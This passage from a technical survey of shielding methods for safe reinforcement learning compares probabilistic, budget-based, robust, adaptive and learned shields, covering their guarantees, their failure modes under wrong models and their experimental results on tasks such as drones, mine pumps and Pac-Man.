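The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. In the power management task it never intervened, and the greedy agent violated the specification with a probability of 48% under a 1% limit. The shield did well in other cases. On the large drone task, for example, it allowed more than the guaranteed shields and still kept the limit, but a designer can't count on that without checking the particular agent. The optimistic shield was no more reliable. On the same drone task, it let the random agent violate the specification with a probability of 78% under a 1% limit.

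The online and offline shields stayed within their risk limits and usually allowed more actions than the strict shield, though the gain was sometimes tiny, and practically zero for the random agent on the small drone task. The offline shields used logs of a million steps, but most were almost as permissive after about 40,000. These tests measured how many actions the shields allowed, not reward, so they don't show how much the extra freedom helped the agents.

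### Letting the agent declare its plans

The impossibility proof relies on the shield not knowing what the agent would do in the other branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent supply that information. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the limit, which is the probability of a violation it may still spend. At every step it declares, along with its action, a budget b(s′) for each possible next state s′. If q is the current budget and P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ after the chosen action, the shield checks that

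Σ P(s′) · b(s′) ≤ q.

If the agent chooses at random, the sum also averages over its actions. Each state's declared budget must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. This minimum is 1 for a bad state, so any probability of reaching one counts in full against the agent's budget.

This check is enough to enforce the limit, q₀. The average budget over all possible runs starts at q₀ and never rises from one step to the next. Every run that reaches a bad state has a budget of 1 when it gets there. If more than a fraction q₀ of the runs ended badly, the average budget would exceed q₀, which the check rules out.

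In the three-stage example, an agent whose first action is hasty uses 0.1 of its allowed risk of 0.2 on the chance of an immediate crash. It can carry at most 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 into the second stage, where another hasty action would need 0.19, so the shield blocks that action. After a careful first action, the agent still has 0.2 and can take a hasty action in the second stage.

In the five-state example, the budgets for the two junctions must satisfy 0.5 · b(left) + 0.5 · b(right) ≤ 0.5, so they can add up to at most 1. An agent whose policy is harmful only on the left declares 1 for the left and 0 for the right, or the reverse if the policy is harmful only on the right, and the shield leaves the policy unchanged. A policy that is harmful at both junctions would need 1 and 1, which fails the check before the coin is tossed. An agent that declares p and 1 − p has the same freedom as under one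 of the saturated shields described above, so by choosing p it in effect chooses which of those shields applies to it.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) generalize the method to models with uncertain probabilities, such as those learned from samples. They describe their shield as sound, meaning that every policy it admits is safe, and optimal, meaning that it admits every safe policy. This does not contradict the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues, who define a shield as a function of the history and the proposed choice of action. In both budget papers, the agent's choice also includes the declared budgets, and the shield keeps track of them, so it can distinguish the left-only policy from the policy that is harmful at both junctions.

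The declaration keeps the theorem from applying. If a fixed rule set the budgets from the history alone, the shield would again depend only on the history and the proposed action, and the theorem would apply. For example, a rule that always split the budget evenly would give the left junction 0.5, so the left-only policy could not take its harmful action with probability 1, even though that policy is safe.

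The permissiveness guarantee is also weaker than the one in the theorem. Every safe policy can pass the shield if it declares its true probability of a violation from each next state as its budget. But the shield can still interfere with a safe policy that declares its budgets badly. This may be acceptable for an agent that learns under the shield, because it can learn to declare them well. A finished policy is harder to use with this shield than with an ordinary post-posed one, because somebody has to work out how the policy would behave in branches it has not visited.

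In theory, the shield barely reduces the best achievable reward if the declarations are good. The 2026 paper proves a bound on the loss when the total reward always lies between −B and B and the shield works on the environment's own states. Let e be the largest error in the shield's estimates of the lowest achievable risk, and let m be the gap between the risk limit and the estimate for the starting state. The best policy under the shield then earns at most 2B · e/(e + m) less than the best safe policy, and no less if the estimates are exact.

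The 2025 experiments support this for small environments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents on a media streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training and testing. In the grid worlds, they reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1, while two established methods that learn to respect a limit without a shield earned much less. The shielded agents learned more slowly than an unrestricted agent, especially when they had to find a bridge or a detour around lava instead of heading straight for the goal.

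Budgets also give the agent more to learn, since it has to choose one for every possible next state as well as choosing an action. In the 2026 experiments, a heuristic set the budgets. The shield checks whatever budgets it receives, so a poor heuristic does not compromise safety. It can lower the reward, though, because the optimality result establishes only that good budgets exist.

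## What can be guaranteed when the model is wrong?

The model that Alshiekh and colleagues take as given can have wrong probabilities or leave out events, and the environment can change after the designer has built the model.

If only the model's probabilities are wrong, a strict shield keeps its guarantee because it doesn't use them. A probabilistic shield loses its guarantee, since it may calculate an action's risk as 3% when the real risk is 10%.

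If the model leaves out an event, such as the water tank's pump delivering 3 litres a second, both kinds of shield lose their guarantee. A change in the environment can cause either problem, and it also makes old data misleading because they still support the old model.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can estimate them from samples, most simply by treating the observed frequencies as exact. Suppose an action causes a crash 10% of the time and the designer tries it 20 times. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no crash, and the shield would then treat the action as free of risk. These errors don't cancel out across actions, because the shield tends to let through the actions whose risk the data understate. A shield built on single best estimates therefore has no guarantee.

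The alternative is an interval model, an MDP that gives a range for each transition probability. A robust shield uses the worst case within the ranges, and an optimistic shield uses the best. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action has an estimated risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. The robust shield blocks this action and the optimistic shield allows it. If the true risk is 12%, the robust shield has blocked the action unnecessarily, and if it is 28%, the optimistic shield has allowed a risk above the limit.

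Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a robust shield with a proof. They sample every action in every state many times and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, for each transition. If an outcome never occurs in N samples, its interval runs from 0 to

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N),

where τ is the accepted chance that this particular interval misses the true value. With τ = 0.05 and N = 20, the upper end is about 17%.

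The shield needs all its intervals to be right at once, so τ has to be much smaller. In a model with 1,000 possible transitions, an overall confidence of 95% requires τ = 0.05/1,000. The upper end of the interval is then 41% after 20 samples without a crash, about 5% after 200, and 0.5% after 2,000.

With a probability of at least 95%, the samples produce ranges that contain all the true probabilities. If they do, every policy the shield admits stays within the risk limit, both during and after training. If any range misses the true probability, the shield could admit policies that exceed the limit for as long as it runs.

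Samples alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, since the upper end of the interval stays above 0 however large N is. The designer must either know which transitions exist or assume that each existing transition has a probability of at least p_min. In the second case, the method adds up the lower ends of the intervals for all observed outcomes. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, any unseen outcome would have a probability below p_min, so the assumption rules it out. With p_min = 5% and the τ from the example above, an action that always leads to the same state needs 207 samples to pass this test. If a real hazard is rarer than p_min, the guarantee no longer holds.

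#### What the caution costs

When the shield learns its ranges from samples, the paper's bound on lost reward gains a second term. The best policy under the shield then earns at most

2B · (ε + ηH/(κ + ηH))

less than the best safe policy, where ε is the earlier fraction e/(e + m). The second term comes from the width of the ranges: η is the largest difference between the true transition probabilities and any others the ranges allow, H bounds the average number of steps until the run either violates the specification or becomes permanently safe, and κ is the margin by which some policy meets the limit even in the worst case. When later rewards count for less, there is a third source of loss, because the proof has the agent switch to a cautious policy after a certain number of steps.

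More samples reduce η, but the bound is loose. With κ = 0.02 and H = 50, an η of only 0.0004 makes the second term one half, which allows a loss of B. In the general formula, H also grows exponentially with the number of states. The bound shows which quantities matter, but the experiments give a better indication of the size of the loss.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields built on best estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields always met it. They earned less reward when data were scarce, but came close to the reward of a shield with the exact model as the samples increased. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave such wide ranges that no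 robust shield could be built.

Each of the three runs per setting measured safety over only 15 episodes, too few to check a small risk limit precisely, so the evidence that the robust shields are safe is mainly the proof. The method also requires trying every action, including the dangerous ones, before the shield exists. This does no harm in a simulator, but the ranges then describe the simulator rather than the real system. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds its interval model from a fixed dataset collected by an earlier policy.

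Robust shields also tolerate some change in the environment. The proof allows an adversary to pick new probabilities from the ranges at every step, so the guarantee still holds if the real probabilities drift within those ranges. But the ranges reflect uncertainty about past probabilities, so they narrow as data accumulate, and the shield then tolerates less drift. The method doesn't test whether the probabilities have left the ranges.

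### Learning the probabilities while acting

Brorholt and colleagues drop the separate sampling phase. Their shield starts with the transition graph, which shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent collects data as it learns, and every 1,000 episodes the method updates the probability ranges and computes a new shield. The shield normally allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk within 5% over a 100-step horizon. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

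In this setup, a robust shield can keep blocking an action indefinitely. If the action has a wide range, the shield blocks it, so the agent never tries it and the range stays wide. The shield treats a rarely tried action much like one that data have shown to be dangerous.

To get out of this trap, the agent ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and picks any action at random. When Brorholt and colleagues limited these random choices to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made little difference in some environments because the first route was good enough. The agent missed better routes in two others, where it had to pass a predator to reach a goal or visit checkpoints near a gravity well.

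The remedy removes any firm guarantee during training, since a single random action can be fatal. The evidence for its safety therefore comes from experiments, with results averaged over 100 runs in each of five small environments. In most of them, the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. In the gravity environment, an unshielded agent's final policy crashed in 99% of episodes, compared with 4% for the adaptive shield. However, the adaptive shield's average reward was 8, while the shield with the true probabilities reached 20 at a similar crash rate.

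The robust version was not always safer. In an aircraft task where another plane changes altitude at random, 8% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The agent had found a mediocre route early and visited it often, so the ranges along it were narrow. Less familiar routes looked worse because their ranges were wide, so the shield kept the agent on the familiar route. An optimistic shield avoids this problem by allowing unfamiliar actions until the data suggest they are unsafe, but the agent may have to cause harm to produce those data.

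Updating the shield also disrupts learning. Before the first update, the shield classifies every action as unsafe and relies on its fallback rule. That update changes the set of allowed actions so much that the agent effectively faces a new environment. In three of the five environments, reward dropped at this point and recovered as the policy adapted. More frequent updates do not always help. In the predator task, updating every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5 to −10, but in a task with sinkholes the same change raised it from 57 to 85.

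All of this assumes that the graph is right. If it lacks a transition, no amount of data on the listed transitions will make the shield guard against the missing one.

### Eliminating wrong models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) handle structural errors by starting with several candidate models, each with a computer-checked proof that its control rules are safe if the model is right. For a robot, one candidate might assume that an obstacle stands still, another that it moves in a straight line, and a third that it moves in a circle. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. Whenever an observation contradicts a candidate, the method removes that candidate, which can allow more actions.

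Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. The wrong models can then only make the shield too cautious, so the agent is safe even before it discovers which ones are wrong. It can discover this faster by choosing safe actions for which the models predict different outcomes. In a simulated cruise control task with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method that used a single model.

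If none of the candidate models is accurate, the proof does not apply. Observations may then eliminate every candidate, and once none remain, every action is trivially "safe under all remaining models". The algorithm as written would then allow every action, much like the water tank's shield once its abstraction has failed.

A later change in the environment causes a similar problem, because the method may already have discarded the model that is now accurate. Fulton and Platzer partly address this with a version for multi-stage tasks that restores all the candidate models at the start of each stage.

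A list of candidates is also a crude way to describe an unknown quantity such as braking power. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves safety once for a family of models, and the shield fills in bounds on the unknown quantities at run time. One example is a train whose brakes respond to commands in an unknown but linear way. The shield assumes the weakest braking consistent with the measurements so far. At 20 metres a second, a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 m/s² means a stopping distance of 400 metres. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8 m/s², the distance falls to 250 metres and the train may keep its speed for longer.

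The shield is safe before it has learned anything, provided that the initial bounds are valid. Its guarantee is probabilistic, because noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound. The designer must also correctly specify the form of the model and the size of the measurement noise. The train example assumes a constant braking response and only tightens its bounds, so brakes that wear out later would violate that assumption. The framework can handle some variation, such as a track whose slope changes, if the designer knows a limit on how quickly it changes.

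### Repairing assumptions at run time

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors that the designer did not anticipate. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic in which a specification has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system provides these guarantees". Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include rules for every step and goals that must be met again and again. Computing a shield is much faster with this restriction than for temporal logic in general.

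The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the shield has no valid action.

A monitor compares each observation with the assumptions. When one fails, the method pauses the agent and starts a repair:

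1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
2. A second program checks whether the system can still provide all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
3. If it can't, the second program produces a strategy by which the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees.
4. The method computes a new shield and the agent resumes.

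For the mine, the repair drops the assumption and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. The table shows how several controllers performed after the assumption failed. The learning agents had trained for 200,000 steps while the assumption still held.

| Controller | Average reward | Episodes that met the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
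| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Agent with a static shield | −747 | 0% |
| Agent with run-time repair | −765 | 100% |

With the repaired shield, the agent earned only slightly less reward than with the static one, and much more than the fixed controller that followed the same rules. But the 100% refers to the repaired rules, which no longer require pumping when the water is high if methane is present.

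#### Goals the agent must eventually reach

A shield can't force an agent to reach a goal "eventually", because the agent can always put it off. The shield of Georgescu and colleagues instead keeps such goals achievable by blocking any action after which the environment could prevent the agent from ever reaching them. For the mine, they added the goal of always clearing high water eventually. This was impossible under the original assumptions, since methane could stay forever and keep the pump off, so they had to assume that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring. No finite observation can disprove that assumption, so the monitor can only issue a warning after a long wait.

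A repair may also remove goals. In a modified version of the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and must never run out of oxygen. During testing, oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached 48 units. In one logged repair, the method dropped two of the rescue goals and kept the oxygen rule. Agents with this shield never ran out of oxygen and scored 59 on average, compared with 76 when the designers had repaired the shield in advance. With a static shield, agents ran out of oxygen in every episode.

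The timing of the change helped. The submarine rises 4 units per step from a maximum depth of 92, so it needs up to 23 steps to surface, which takes up to 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate. If the change had come with 40 units left, a submarine at full depth, where the old shield allowed it to be, would already have had too little oxygen to surface before the monitor detected the change.

The soundness theorem does not rule out this case, because it establishes only that the repaired specification fits the observations and that the system can satisfy it from its current position. If the original safety rule has become impossible to keep, the repair weakens that rule too. Until an assumption visibly fails, the old shield stays in use and does not protect against the error.

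### Shields learned without a given model

Some shields start without a model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns an automaton from the agent's experience during training and regularly computes a new shield from it. The method merges situations that have led to similar results, so the shield can sometimes block a harmful action the agent has never tried. The shield allows actions it has no evidence about, because blocking them would stop the agent from exploring.

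The paper proves safety only once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. Until then, the agent may have to cause a particular kind of harm before the shield can prevent it. In all seven test tasks, agents with this shield had fewer training episodes with undesired behavior than agents without one. They had 77% fewer in a car racing game, but in a grid world with another robot they had about 5,600 compared with 7,000.

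Incorrect merging can also block useful actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that errors in a learned shield can rule out the best safe action. This may explain why, in the grid world of Waga and colleagues, 73% of the final controllers' episodes were safe with the shield, compared with 80% without it. In a taxi task, the share of safe episodes rose from 57% to 100% with the shield.

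*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network for environments with continuous states and actions. The agent first acts without a shield for 500 to 1,000 episodes. The network then learns to place actions that ended in failure far from those that ended in success. The shield allows a new action only if a certain number of its nearest neighbors are safe. It raises this number when violations become more frequent than usual and lowers it when they become rarer.

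Bethell and colleagues' shield had about 50% fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, but they prove no safety guarantee. If the shield finds no action that looks safe, it lets the agent take the action it originally chose. The shield can react when the environment becomes more dangerous, but only after violations have occurred.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains several neural networks to predict what the environment will do and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. A safety filter then learns to avoid both failures and situations where the predictions are uncertain. As the agent collects data near the edge of the region it knows, that region grows and the filter becomes less restrictive.

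On a pole-balancing task and a simulated walking robot, this method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe learning methods, and it matched or exceeded their performance. It needs some initial data from the real environment, and its safety has again been measured but not proved. The filter protects the agent only where low disagreement among the networks means accurate predictions. If all the networks make the same mistake, their disagreement stays low and the filter does not intervene.
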